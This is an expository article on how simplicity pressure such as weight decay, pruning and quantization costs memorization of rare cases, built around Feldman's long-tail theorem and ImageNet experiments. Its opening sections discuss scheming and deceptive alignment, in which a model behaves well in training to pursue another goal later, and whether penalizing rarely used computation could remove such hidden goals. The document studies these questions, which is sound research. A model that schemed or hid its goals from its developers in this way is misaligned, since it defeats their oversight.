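# What strong simplicity pressure costs in memorization and rare-case behavior

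## Simplicity pressure, memorization and rare cases

Simplicity pressure is any penalty, limit or edit that favors a simpler machine-learning model over a more complex one that fits the data better. Developers of language models routinely apply some of it by shrinking the weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) slightly at every training step, and they often compress the finished network so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives their developers intend, have considered deliberately applying much more. That could remove behavior a model needs only in rare cases. A simple model can capture the patterns that cover most of its data, but anything those patterns miss takes extra storage, which improves the overall fit little if the case seldom comes up. Obscure facts and photographs taken from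 odd angles are examples, and a model's refusal of an unusual harmful request may be another.

### The alignment motive

Proponents of strong simplicity pressure hope that the intended objective is simpler than the unintended ones that would look the same in training. A model that schemes, meaning that it behaves well in training so as to pursue some other goal later, needs that other goal and some reasoning about when to hide it. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, grants that this reasoning might take extra parameters. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, add that trained networks lean toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly on a subtle cue. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues instead that simplicity pressure favors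 deception once the intended objective is complicated enough. Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for finding plans and a goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between an aligned model and a deceptive one. The aligned model has to encode the whole intended objective, while the deceptive model needs only the simplest long-term goal and can infer what its trainers want from its picture of the world. Carlsmith suspects that the difference is tiny either way. Any capable model already has a concept of honesty, so its goal only has to point to that concept, and with 2^50 concepts to choose from, the pointer takes at most about 50 extra bits.

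An awkward consequence of Belrose and Pope's argument is that a bias against functions that change abruptly on a subtle cue would also disfavor a refusal that depends on one detail in an otherwise ordinary request.

### Weight decay, pruning and quantization

Weight decay is the most familiar form of the pressure. In the textbook version, training minimizes the loss (a measure of the model's errors) plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as the L2 penalty:

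loss(θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖²

Here θ stands for the weights and λ for the strength of the penalty. With a learning rate γ, each step of plain gradient descent moves the weights so as to reduce the loss and also multiplies every weight by 1 − γλ. Language models mostly use AdamW, an optimizer that performs the two operations separately. As Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, set it out, step t consists of a gradient update and then a decay update:

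θ′ₜ = θₜ − γₜ · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

θₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − γₜ · λ · θₜ

The symbols m̂ and v̂ are running estimates of the gradient and its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first line divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. It would also rescale a penalty added to the loss, whereas the second line shrinks every weight by the same fraction.

The usual default weight decay for language models is λ = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight that gets no support from the data then shrinks by 0.003% per step and halves in about 23,000 steps. At λ = 1, it halves in about 2,300. A weight that serves only one rare kind of example gets support only when such an example appears, so the strength of the decay helps determine how often those examples must appear for the weight to persist. Han and colleagues found that extreme values, such as λ = 10, can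 substantially degrade pretraining. They also note that in modern pretraining, which often passes over the data only once, weight decay mainly keeps optimization stable. It is therefore an imperfect proxy for a preference for simple models.

The tendency of unused weights to fade could also be useful for alignment. *Training Trace Priors*, a set of working notes, proposes penalizing parts of a model that are rarely active in training, arguing that any computation for turning against the developers would have to stay inactive until deployment. A commenter suggested ordinary weight decay as a simpler "use it or lose it" rule. The author doubted that this would suffice, because a deceptive computation could run in a different part of the network each time.

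The notes also include the most important objection for rare cases, which is that a model sometimes has to respond to unusual events. For example, an image classifier trained on many cats and few dogs would be penalized for having a separate dog detector. The author proposes exempting any part that has switched on at least some fixed number of times. This protects the dog detector, but not a response that was needed only once or twice in training, which this measure can't distinguish from hidden machinery.

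Pruning and quantization act on a network after training. Pruning sets some weights to zero, often those already closest to zero. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits each. A network with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. Engineers use both methods to save memory and time, generally without considering alignment, but the edits still limit how much a network can hold. Their timing matters for rare cases. Weight decay acts during training, when an example can recur and restore the weights it depends on, whereas what pruning or quantization removes stays lost unless engineers train the network further.

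### What counts as memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorization a definition that experimenters can measure. Take a training algorithm A, a training set S, and the example numbered i in that set, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The memorization score is the difference between two probabilities:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

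Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 100 networks train on a set that includes a photograph of a heron from directly above, labeled "bird", and 92 of them label it correctly. Another 100 train without the photograph, and 17 label it correctly. The score is 0.92 − 0.17 = 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5, so the heron's label counts as memorized. For an ordinary picture of a robin, the counts might be 99 and 98, a score of 0.01, because networks can learn its label from the other robins in the set.

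Feldman proved that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a learning algorithm must memorize examples that occur only once to come close to the best possible accuracy. A high memorization score therefore does not mean that something has gone wrong, even though the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. The standard theory of regularization had treated fitting every outlier as a failure to avoid. Regularization and model compression both limit memorization, so by Feldman's proof both reduce accuracy on such data. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of competing definitions of memorization, also conclude that memorization and overfitting are distinct.

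The memorization score was built for labels, but people also use "memorization" for storing facts and reciting text. A language model stores a fact when it can answer a question about it, such as the year a minor novelist was born, however the question is worded. It recites text when it reproduces a passage of its training data word for word or nearly so. Usynin and colleagues worry about recitation chiefly because the passage may be private. A model can give the novelist's birth year without being able to reproduce any sentence that mentioned it, and it can recite a poem yet fail a question about the third line. Fitting labels requires neither ability. Usynin and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted large datasets with completely random labels, which have no pattern to find, so the networks had to store every right answer. A method that stops recitation may therefore preserve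 facts or destroy them, so its effect on facts has to be measured separately.

### When an exception is worth its bits

Description length puts a price on all this. It is the number of bits needed to write down a model plus the number needed to write down whatever the model fails to predict. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give it for a model p and a set of inputs x with labels y:

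description length = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x)

L(p) is the length of the model itself. Encoding each label then takes more bits the less probable the model made it. A label takes no bits if the model was certain of it, 1 bit if the model assigned it a probability of 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if the probability was 1/100.

Suppose that a model has learned a general pattern and that one input breaks it. An input like this is an exception, a case whose correct answer cannot be worked out from the pattern that fits the others. To store it, the model has to pick out one of 1,000,000 possible inputs, which takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits, and attach one of 1,000 possible labels, which takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10.0 bits. The entry costs about 29.9 bits. Without it, the model gives the right label a probability of 1/100 and pays 6.6 bits every time the input occurs. Since 29.9 divided by 6.6 is 4.5, the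 entry shortens the total description only if the input occurs at least five times in the training data. Now strengthen the simplicity pressure by counting every bit of the model twice. The entry costs 59.8 bits and the break-even point rises to 9 occurrences. With a weight w on model size, an entry of B bits, and a probability q of the right answer without the entry, storage pays when the number of occurrences k satisfies

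k > w · B / log₂(1/q)

An exception must occur a certain number of times before storing it is worthwhile, and that number rises in proportion to the simplicity pressure. Doubling the weight on simplicity removes exceptions that occur five to eight times but keeps those that occur a hundred times, so average accuracy may hardly change. The threshold also depends on how badly the general pattern fails. If the pattern gives the right label a one-in-a-million chance, storing the exception is worthwhile from the second occurrence; if it gives even odds, the exception must occur 30 times. This somewhat favors safety behavior, because a model that would otherwise almost always comply with a harmful request incurs a large loss on each refusal in its training data, which justifies more storage.

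By these figures, Carlsmith's 50 bits are fewer than it takes to store two exceptions. If two goals fit the training data equally well, even a slight penalty on length would in principle favor the shorter one. But training is noisy, so anyone who wanted to be sure of that result would increase the penalty, which would also put pressure on every exception the model has stored.

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks behave as the formula predicts. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five, in images that also carried a color loosely tied to the answer and a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. Color was easy to learn but unreliable, and using the digit's shape took more bits. The watermarks predicted the answer very well, but a network had to memorize them pattern by pattern. In one arrangement, the networks relied on color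 when data were scarce and switched to shape as the training set grew. In another, they switched from shape to the watermarks, and the theory predicted that a larger bank would delay the switch. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed training set sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. The task is small, and its clues separate more cleanly than those in real data usually do. Under the theory, storing the examples outright can also be the shortest description when there are very few of them, so a preference for short descriptions does not always work against memorization.

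Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, found a similar progression in an agent that learns from reward. A simulated mouse searched a grid for cheese, which lay in the top-left corner in some episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way. In the last stage it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. The policy's estimated complexity rose from about 28 to 126 and then to 329. The mouse kept the corner-seeking policy for a long time, although that policy is right for only one common arrangement and wrong for many others, and nobody had added a penalty for complexity. Elliott and colleagues also derive a condition under which an idealized learner prefers a simple misaligned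 policy to the intended one: the reduction in complexity must exceed the loss in performance multiplied by a factor that grows with the amount of data. As in the break-even rule, more data can justify more complexity.

All these calculations depend on how one counts bits. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) points out that the simplicity-based probability of any given function can be made arbitrarily large or small by the choice of idealized computer that runs the descriptions. For a related reason, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a program that would reproduce a network's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses for it. Weight decay penalizes the size of weights, pruning cuts their number, and quantization cuts their precision, so a rare behavior could survive one of these and not another.

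Whether safety behavior survives simplicity pressure depends on how the model represents it. Suppose that safety training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model, among other things, to decline harmful requests, includes 100 unusual harmful requests, each appearing once, and that the model would otherwise decline each with a probability of 1/100. The model might learn refusal as a compact rule, such as "decline whatever would help a person do serious harm", built from concepts it needs anyway. If the rule adds 200 bits to the model, it saves 664 bits over the 100 requests, which is still a net saving when each bit of the model counts three times. The model might instead store the refusals as 100 separate exceptions at 29.9 bits each. Each exception would save only 6.6 bits, so none would give a net saving even without added simplicity pressure, and a test of common harmful requests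 would not reveal that these refusals were missing.

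## Feldman's proof that examples seen once must be memorized

Feldman's theorem is in tension with the break-even rule, under which an exception is worth storing only if it occurs often enough in the training data to save as many bits as it takes to store. The theorem applies to long-tailed data, in which many kinds of example are each rare but together make up a sizable share of the whole. It gives a formula for how much accuracy an algorithm loses on such data by not memorizing the examples that appear only once in training.

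### The model

Feldman starts with a simple model that has N possible inputs, or points. No point resembles any other, so a learner has no similar points to generalize from. Each point has a correct label and a frequency, the probability that the next input will be that point. Feldman sets the frequencies by picking a value for each point at random from a list, then rescaling the values to sum to 1. He draws the labels separately, also at random. The learning algorithm receives n labeled examples and then has to label new inputs from the same source.

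The algorithm may know the list of frequencies, but it does not know which point has which frequency. It cannot infer this from the labels, because Feldman draws them independently of the frequencies. In the most important case, the labels of other points do not help predict a point's label either, just as ten thousand entries in a telephone directory do not help a reader work out the number of a subscriber who is missing from it.

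### The theorem and its proof

The proof first estimates how common a point is from how often it has appeared. If a point has frequency α, the probability that it turns up at ℓ given places in the dataset and nowhere else is α^ℓ · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ). Weighting every possible α by this probability gives the point's expected frequency:

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ · (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

E stands for the average over the frequencies a point might have. For a singleton, the only training example of its kind, ℓ is 1:

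τ₁ = E[α² · (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α · (1 − α)^(n−1)]

The algorithm's expected error is a sum over all N points. Each point contributes the probability that the model mislabels it, multiplied by its expected frequency. If the point appeared in training, the algorithm has seen the correct label, so it can bring this contribution down to zero. If it mislabels the point anyway, it pays τ_ℓ. If the point never appeared, no algorithm can do better than to guess the most probable label. The lowest achievable error, opt, therefore consists entirely of wrong guesses about points that were missing from the training data, and any other error is avoidable:

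error ≥ opt + Σ_ℓ τ_ℓ · (number of points with ℓ appearances that the model mislabels)

This is Feldman's Theorem 2.3, which holds for every learning algorithm and every individual dataset. An algorithm reaches opt by memorizing all the labels and making its best guess elsewhere, and it doesn't need to know the list of frequencies.

The theorem is about fitting the training labels, but it also shows memorization when the algorithm cannot work out a singleton's label from the rest of the data. If ten labels are equally likely, a model that hasn't trained on the singleton would get it right 10% of the time. If the model always gets it right after training on it, the singleton's memorization score is the difference, 0.9.

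### What the loss comes to

Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Image and text datasets often have tails of roughly this shape. With 50,000 points and n = 50,000 training examples, τ₁, the average frequency of a point that has appeared once, is about 0.47/n, or a little under 1 in 100,000. That is about five times the frequency of the rarest point, which is 0.09/n.

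About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. Multiplying 8,500 by 0.47/50,000 gives 0.08, so the singletons account for about 8% of future inputs. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that has memorized none of the singletons still guesses a tenth of them correctly, so it loses 0.9 × 8%, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

The best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, because points that never appeared in training make up about 17% of future inputs and it guesses nine-tenths of them wrong. The expected share of singletons is also about 17%, since it is the sum of α(1 − α)^(n−1) over all points, while the expected share of new inputs is the nearly identical sum of α(1 − α)^n. Failing to memorize singletons raises the error from about 15% to 22%. With two labels instead of ten, a guess is right half the time, and failing to memorize singletons adds 4 percentage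 points to an optimal error of 8.5%.

Regularization and compression seldom prevent memorization altogether. Feldman represents their effect as a cap γ on every example's memorization score. If the best guess without the example is right with probability p, each singleton then costs at least τ₁ · (1 − p − γ). With ten labels and a cap of 0.5, the last factor is 0.4. Feldman worked out three cases with that cap, again with Zipf frequencies:

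| Points | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Error added by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

With more data, the cap adds less error in absolute terms, but the best achievable error falls faster. The cap raises the error by about a third with 10,000 examples and nearly doubles it with 50,000. The proportional increase is therefore larger for a developer who trains on plenty of data and expects a low error rate.

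The loss of accuracy also differs between groups. Feldman considers a dataset in which 50,000 examples come from one group and 10,000 from another, with each group having 5,000 points of its own. The same cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. A small, varied set of safety examples inside a much larger training set would be affected like the smaller group if its labels were as hard to infer. Feldman suggests regularizing or compressing less for the groups that would lose the most accuracy, which a developer can do only after identifying them.

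### Useful and useless singletons

Memorizing a singleton helps only if the same kind of input comes up again, and for many singletons it never does. Skipping those would save storage without reducing accuracy, but the algorithm cannot distinguish them from the rest.

One of Feldman's examples illustrates this with a training set of 1,000. Half of all inputs come from 500 points that each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 points that each have a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000. About 184 of the 500 more common points will appear exactly once in the training set. About 500 of the very rare points will also appear, nearly all of them once. Of these roughly 684 points seen once, the 184 more common ones are worth memorizing because they account for 18.4% of future inputs, while the 500 very rare ones account for 0.05%.

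Each singleton has appeared once, and nothing else about it indicates its true frequency, so each has the same 27% chance (184/684) of being useful. Leaving out a random half of them would lose about 92 useful labels. An algorithm that knew the true frequencies could ignore all 500 flukes and lose almost nothing.

Feldman's model assumes that no one has outside knowledge about which rare examples matter, but developers sometimes do. Someone who writes a training example about an unusual poison, for instance, knows why it was included. Ordinary weight decay and pruning don't use that knowledge, so they give the example no special protection.

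### When the loss vanishes

The harm from forgetting singletons depends on how much of the probability lies at frequencies near 1/n, where a point is likely to appear about once in training and has a fair chance of appearing again. Even when a dataset is full of singletons, a model can sometimes forget them without losing accuracy. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of inputs whose frequency lies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. If there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around 1/n, τ₁ is at most twice the largest frequency below the gap.

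Suppose again that there are 1,000 training examples, but half of all inputs come from 25 points with a frequency of 2% each and the rest from a million points with a frequency of 1 in 2,000,000 each. Each of the 25 common points will appear about 20 times, and the other half of the dataset will consist almost entirely of points that appear once. Forgetting all 500 or so of these would affect only 0.025% of future inputs. So even when a dataset has many rare examples, simplicity pressure does much harm only if a substantial share of future inputs comes from kinds that appear about once in training.

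### From points to photographs

In real data, inputs rarely recur exactly. A model could mislabel every photograph in its training set and still do well on new ones, so we can't draw conclusions about images from the basic theorem alone. Feldman therefore replaces points with subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples, such as herons photographed from above. All members of a subpopulation share a label, and frequencies are assigned to subpopulations instead of individual points.

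The theorem also needs coupling, Feldman's term for the assumption that a model's prediction for a training example is related to its predictions for the rest of that example's subpopulation. For singletons, coupling has a strength λ₁ between 0 and 1. The distribution of predictions for the training example and the distribution for a random member of its subpopulation may differ by at most 1 − λ₁. The penalty for failing to fit a singleton becomes λ₁ · τ₁. If λ₁ is 1, learning one overhead heron teaches the model about all of them. If λ₁ is 0.5, the 7% loss in the Zipf example becomes 3.5%.

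Feldman shows that coupling is strong for certain linear classifiers with many input features. It is also strong for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, provided that subpopulations are compact and far apart. Feldman infers that deep networks are probably coupled too, because they share some properties with both. This inference is the least secure step in applying the theorem to neural networks, and Feldman later tested its consequences on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

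The result is weaker but still holds when some labels are wrong. Let κ be the margin by which the label in the dataset is more likely to be correct than any other. Each singleton that a model fails to fit then raises the model's expected error by κ · τ₁. If annotators replaced a fifth of all labels with random ones, κ would be 0.8, and the loss in the Zipf example would fall from about 7% to a little under 6%. The best strategy is still to memorize every singleton's label, including the wrong ones, because that label is the best evidence about its subpopulation. If a subpopulation has many other examples, a model can use their labels to detect a wrong one, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm.

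### Why description length gives a different answer

Under the break-even rule, a point in the Zipf example is worth storing only if it occurs at least six times. Picking out one of 50,000 points takes 15.6 bits and recording one of ten labels takes 3.3, so an entry takes 18.9 bits. Without the entry, the label takes 3.3 bits each time the point occurs. By the same arithmetic as before, the points that appear one to five times account for about 19% of future inputs. A model that followed the rule strictly would have an error of about 33%, more than twice the optimum.

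A more efficient way of listing the stored points would lower the threshold, but never to one, because the entry has to contain the label, and writing an unpredictable label into the model takes as many bits as writing it down separately. The rule stores a singleton only when the general pattern gives the correct label an extremely low probability, below about one in a billion for the earlier 29.9-bit entry.

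The rule and the theorem disagree because they treat storage and future inputs differently. Description length includes the bits needed to store an entry and subtracts only the bits the entry saves on the training data. Feldman's theorem ignores storage and counts future inputs. In the Zipf example, a point that appeared once in training will appear about nine times in the next million inputs. If the description also had to cover the labels of those inputs, the entry would save about 31 bits, more than the 18.9 bits needed to store it. But a training procedure has only the training data, where the point occurs once.

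Feldman finds the same limitation in standard learning theory. Many classical guarantees bound a model's error on new data by its training error plus a penalty for complexity. A guarantee made without assumptions about the frequencies must hold even when every singleton is a fluke, in which case memorizing them doesn't help. Anyone who used such a bound to decide how much to memorize would memorize none of the singletons. The bound would still be correct, but it only limits how large the error can be, so it is a poor guide to which model has the lowest error.

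### Memorizing whole examples

So far, memorizing an example has meant storing its label. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks a nearly optimal model has to contain almost everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. They measured this by how much a model would reveal about its training set to someone who already knew everything about the source of the data, since anything that person could still learn must be specific to the examples themselves.

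One of their tasks is a simplified version of predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of random bits. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random place, with some bits flipped by noise. The model has to predict the next bit when given another beginning of the string. With only one example, the model cannot determine where the next test will stop or which bits are wrong, so it has to keep the whole example, errors included.

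In another task, each cluster fixes a small number of features and leaves the rest random. With 10,000 features and 1,000 clusters, each cluster would fix a few hundred features. A single example does not show which features are fixed, so an accurate learner has to store a constant fraction of all 10,000. A learner that knew the clusters in advance could do equally well with a far smaller model. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data of this kind and reconstructed the singletons by querying the trained models, recovering more than 97% of the bits on average.

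A model cannot contain more information about its training data than its own length in bits, so in these tasks, compressing it below the length that the singletons require also limits its accuracy. Removing only the irrelevant features would do no harm, but the developer cannot yet tell from the data which features those are.

Brown and colleagues also strengthen the point about useless singletons with a version that has some moderately rare subpopulations and an enormous number of extremely rare ones. A good learner has to store full examples from both because it cannot tell them apart. If it could, ignoring the extremely rare ones would reduce accuracy by only an exponentially small amount. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the results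 to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant detail that the learner cannot separate.

### How the requirement falls with more examples

The proofs of Brown and colleagues cover only subpopulations with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) covers subpopulations with several. In its basic problem, a model trained on n examples from a cluster, each with d features, has to classify a new point as belonging to the cluster or to the background.

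Two members of a cluster resemble each other only weakly, through small correlations spread over many features. Most of what a model stores about a training example is therefore irrelevant to a new one. If only a fraction ρ of the stored information carries over, the model must store on the order of 1/ρ bits to gain one useful bit. For bell-shaped clusters and a single example, ρ is about 1/d, so the model has to store on the order of d bits. Averaging n examples cancels some of the noise and raises ρ to about n/d, which reduces the requirement to about d/n bits.

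Required memorization falls faster when a cluster fixes some features exactly, as in Brown and colleagues' second task, because the learner can discard every feature on which two examples disagree. Over the range that the theorem covers, each further example cuts the required memorization to about a quarter of its previous level. In both settings, simple algorithms come close to the lower limit, so the limit reflects the difficulty of the task and not just a weakness in the proof.

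Feldman and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of many clusters. With 1,000 equally common clusters and about 6,900 training examples, only about seven clusters will have a single example, so a theorem about singletons guarantees hardly any memorization. Yet an accurate model still has to store on the order of d/7 bits for a typical cluster, apart from logarithmic factors. The need for memorization therefore declines gradually as examples accumulate. This suggests that, under strong simplicity pressure, it would help to collect several examples of each rare kind that matters, so that the model can represent that kind in fewer bits. Collecting more data from the same source helps less, because a long tail keeps supplying new kinds that have appeared only once.

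### How far the assumptions hold

The argument depends on the learner being unable to predict the labels from other data. Suppose that in the Zipf example a model could infer a singleton's label from the remaining data 90% of the time. Failing to memorize the singletons would then add 0.8% to the error instead of 7%. If the model could always infer the label, it would add nothing, however long the tail. A model could likewise refuse unusual harmful requests without memorizing examples of them if a compact rule covered them and the training procedure found that rule. Feldman notes that the theorem applies equally when a simple rule exists but the algorithm lacks the computing power to discover it.

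Memorization can be necessary even when labels are predictable. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied inputs that combine several features, some of them very rare. They proved that a linear model that fits its training data can handle new combinations of features that each appeared only once, with an error that depends on the noise in the labels. A model can work out the correct answer for such a combination from the training data, but only if it has retained the individual features.

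They found the same in small neural networks that had to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but some were characters from other alphabets, each seen exactly once in training. Networks that processed the images separately could add up combinations containing two of these characters if they had memorized the training data. Networks that had not memorized it because of large weight decay did much worse, as did networks whose design kept them from combining what they had learned. Feldman's formula leaves out this benefit, because in his model a memorized example helps only with other examples of the same kind. The same failure could affect a safety rule that a model applies by combining a general principle with one rare fact, such as the use of an obscure chemical.

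In 2017 Arpit and colleagues reported that some kinds of regularization made networks much worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting their accuracy on real ones, which seems to contradict the theorem. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, although they scored at most 78% on new images. They were evidently still memorizing. Only two of the methods left the training data noticeably unfitted, and with those two, test accuracy did fall along with the ability to fit random labels. A penalty can therefore look harmless because it is too weak to affect the memorization that matters, so the result is little evidence that a stronger penalty would also be harmless.

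Results from stochastic convex optimization limit the theorem's reach more seriously. There a learner looks for the lowest point of an average of bowl-shaped loss functions, and the data need not have a long tail. *On Traceability in ℓₚ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) identifies an error threshold. To get below it with relatively few samples, an algorithm must retain traces of a constant fraction of its training set, meaning that an observer could tell those examples from fresh ones. Above the threshold, some algorithms leave no such trace of any example. This agrees with Feldman's result in one respect, which is that the last increments of accuracy require memorization.

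*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) goes further, showing that any memorizing algorithm in this setting has a counterpart that does not memorize and has comparable generalization error. In that literature, generalization error usually means the gap between training loss and loss on new data, which can be small even when both losses are high. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) also cautions against reading the necessity of memorization too broadly. These results rule out the general claim that good learning always requires memorization, but they do not refute Feldman's theorem, which concerns unpredictable labels in long-tailed data.

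Feldman's theorem also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the training data and that all errors count equally. Neither assumption suits safety behavior well. People seeking dangerous help may search for requests that the model handles badly, making a rare kind of request much more common in use than in training. And forgetting how to refuse a kind of request with a frequency of one in a billion would barely raise the theorem's error rate, even if a single wrong answer could do great harm.

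## What memorized images add to ImageNet accuracy and what pruning loses

Feldman's proof assumes that one training example can teach a network about others of its kind, and only experiments can show whether this is true of photographs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and in two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 (50,000 small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They changed the training data and kept the network the same, whereas pruning experiments from the same period and a 2026 method for blocking memorization during training restrict the network, which is closer to what simplicity pressure does.

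### Scoring every example at once

Measuring memorization scores directly means training networks with and without each example in turn. To get within about 0.1 of the true score for 50,000 examples, an experimenter would need around 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang reduced this to a few thousand by leaving out many examples at a time:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network on that subset from scratch, then record which images it labels correctly, including the 30% it never saw and the test images.
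3. Repeat with new random subsets, 2,000 times for ImageNet and 4,000 times for each of the other two collections.
4. For each training image, take the share of correct answers among the networks that trained on it and subtract the share among those that did not.

Each ImageNet photograph ends up in the training data of about 1,400 networks and outside that of about 600. The same 2,000 networks provide the scores of all 1.28 million photographs. With t networks and a fraction p of the data left out of each (here 0.3), the mean squared error of a score is at most

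1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

For t = 2,000 this is 0.0024, so a typical error is below 0.05.

The estimate also differs slightly in meaning from the original score, because each network is trained on only 70% of the data. Suppose that two nearly identical photographs are the only ones of their kind, and that a network must train on at least one of them to label either correctly. In the full dataset, removing the first photograph makes no difference because the network can still learn the label from the second, so the original score is 0. Under subsampling, 30% of the networks that lack the first photograph also lack the second, so the estimated score is about 0.3. The method therefore gives a positive score to examples with one near-duplicate as well as to those with none.

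### The cost of removing memorized photographs

About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs, or roughly 410,000, had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. When Feldman and Zhang deleted them and retrained the network, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points from a baseline of about 73%, which is roughly 1,700 fewer correct answers on the 50,000-image test set. Deleting the same number of photographs at random lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, or roughly 1,300 correct answers.

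The difference is modest, but it shows that photographs with high scores contribute more to accuracy than average, even though they include mislabeled and ambiguous pictures that should contribute nothing. Feldman and Zhang suggest that random deletion lowers accuracy less because most photographs are easy and therefore redundant. But a random third of the data also contains about a third of the memorized photographs. If only those mattered and their contributions were additive, random deletion would have lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points. The actual drop was more than twice that, so photographs with low scores must matter too, perhaps because random deletion sometimes removes every member of a small group.

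Deleting images also differs from preventing memorization because the network can still memorize the images that remain. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes an experiment that removed the 5,000 training examples most vulnerable to an attack that detects whether an example was in the training set. Among the other 45,000, the attack's detection rate fell only by about half, to 0.6%, because a new set of examples had become outliers. A network that could not memorize anything might therefore lose more than 3.4 points. But deletion removes everything the network could learn from an image, including features shared with other images, whereas a network under simplicity pressure still trains on that image. The 3.4 points are therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy lost to simplicity pressure, and could be too high or too low.

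Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three text tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. In all three, removing the most memorized examples reduced accuracy markedly more than removing random ones. They note that Feldman and Zhang had judged only by eye whether memorized images were atypical. Zheng and Jiang could check this numerically in the sentiment data, because annotators had marked individual phrases as positive or negative. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, against 23% in negative reviews overall. Such reviews praised the acting, for example, before dismissing the film. Zheng and Jiang estimated memorization with a faster approximation on a single trained model, so their scores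 are not directly comparable with the ImageNet scores.

### Test images that depend on one training image

A better test of Feldman's theory is whether particular training images help networks classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to measure the influence of a training image on a test image. They defined influence as the share of networks trained with the training image that label the test image correctly, minus the same share for networks trained without it. They then counted same-class pairs in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

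| Collection | Pairs | Test images in those pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations with one representative. The dependence is usually partial. For example, an influence of 0.15 might raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 75%. If the influences in ImageNet add up, the pairs contribute at least half a percentage point of accuracy. More than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4, so the total is unlikely to exceed 1.7 points, half the accuracy lost by deleting all the memorized photographs.

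The effect was more concentrated in CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the pairs, at most 1,015 or about 2% of the training set. Over 100 training runs, average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 linked test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. That drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Accuracy on the rest of the test set hardly changed, so a developer who checked only typical images would have missed almost all of the loss.

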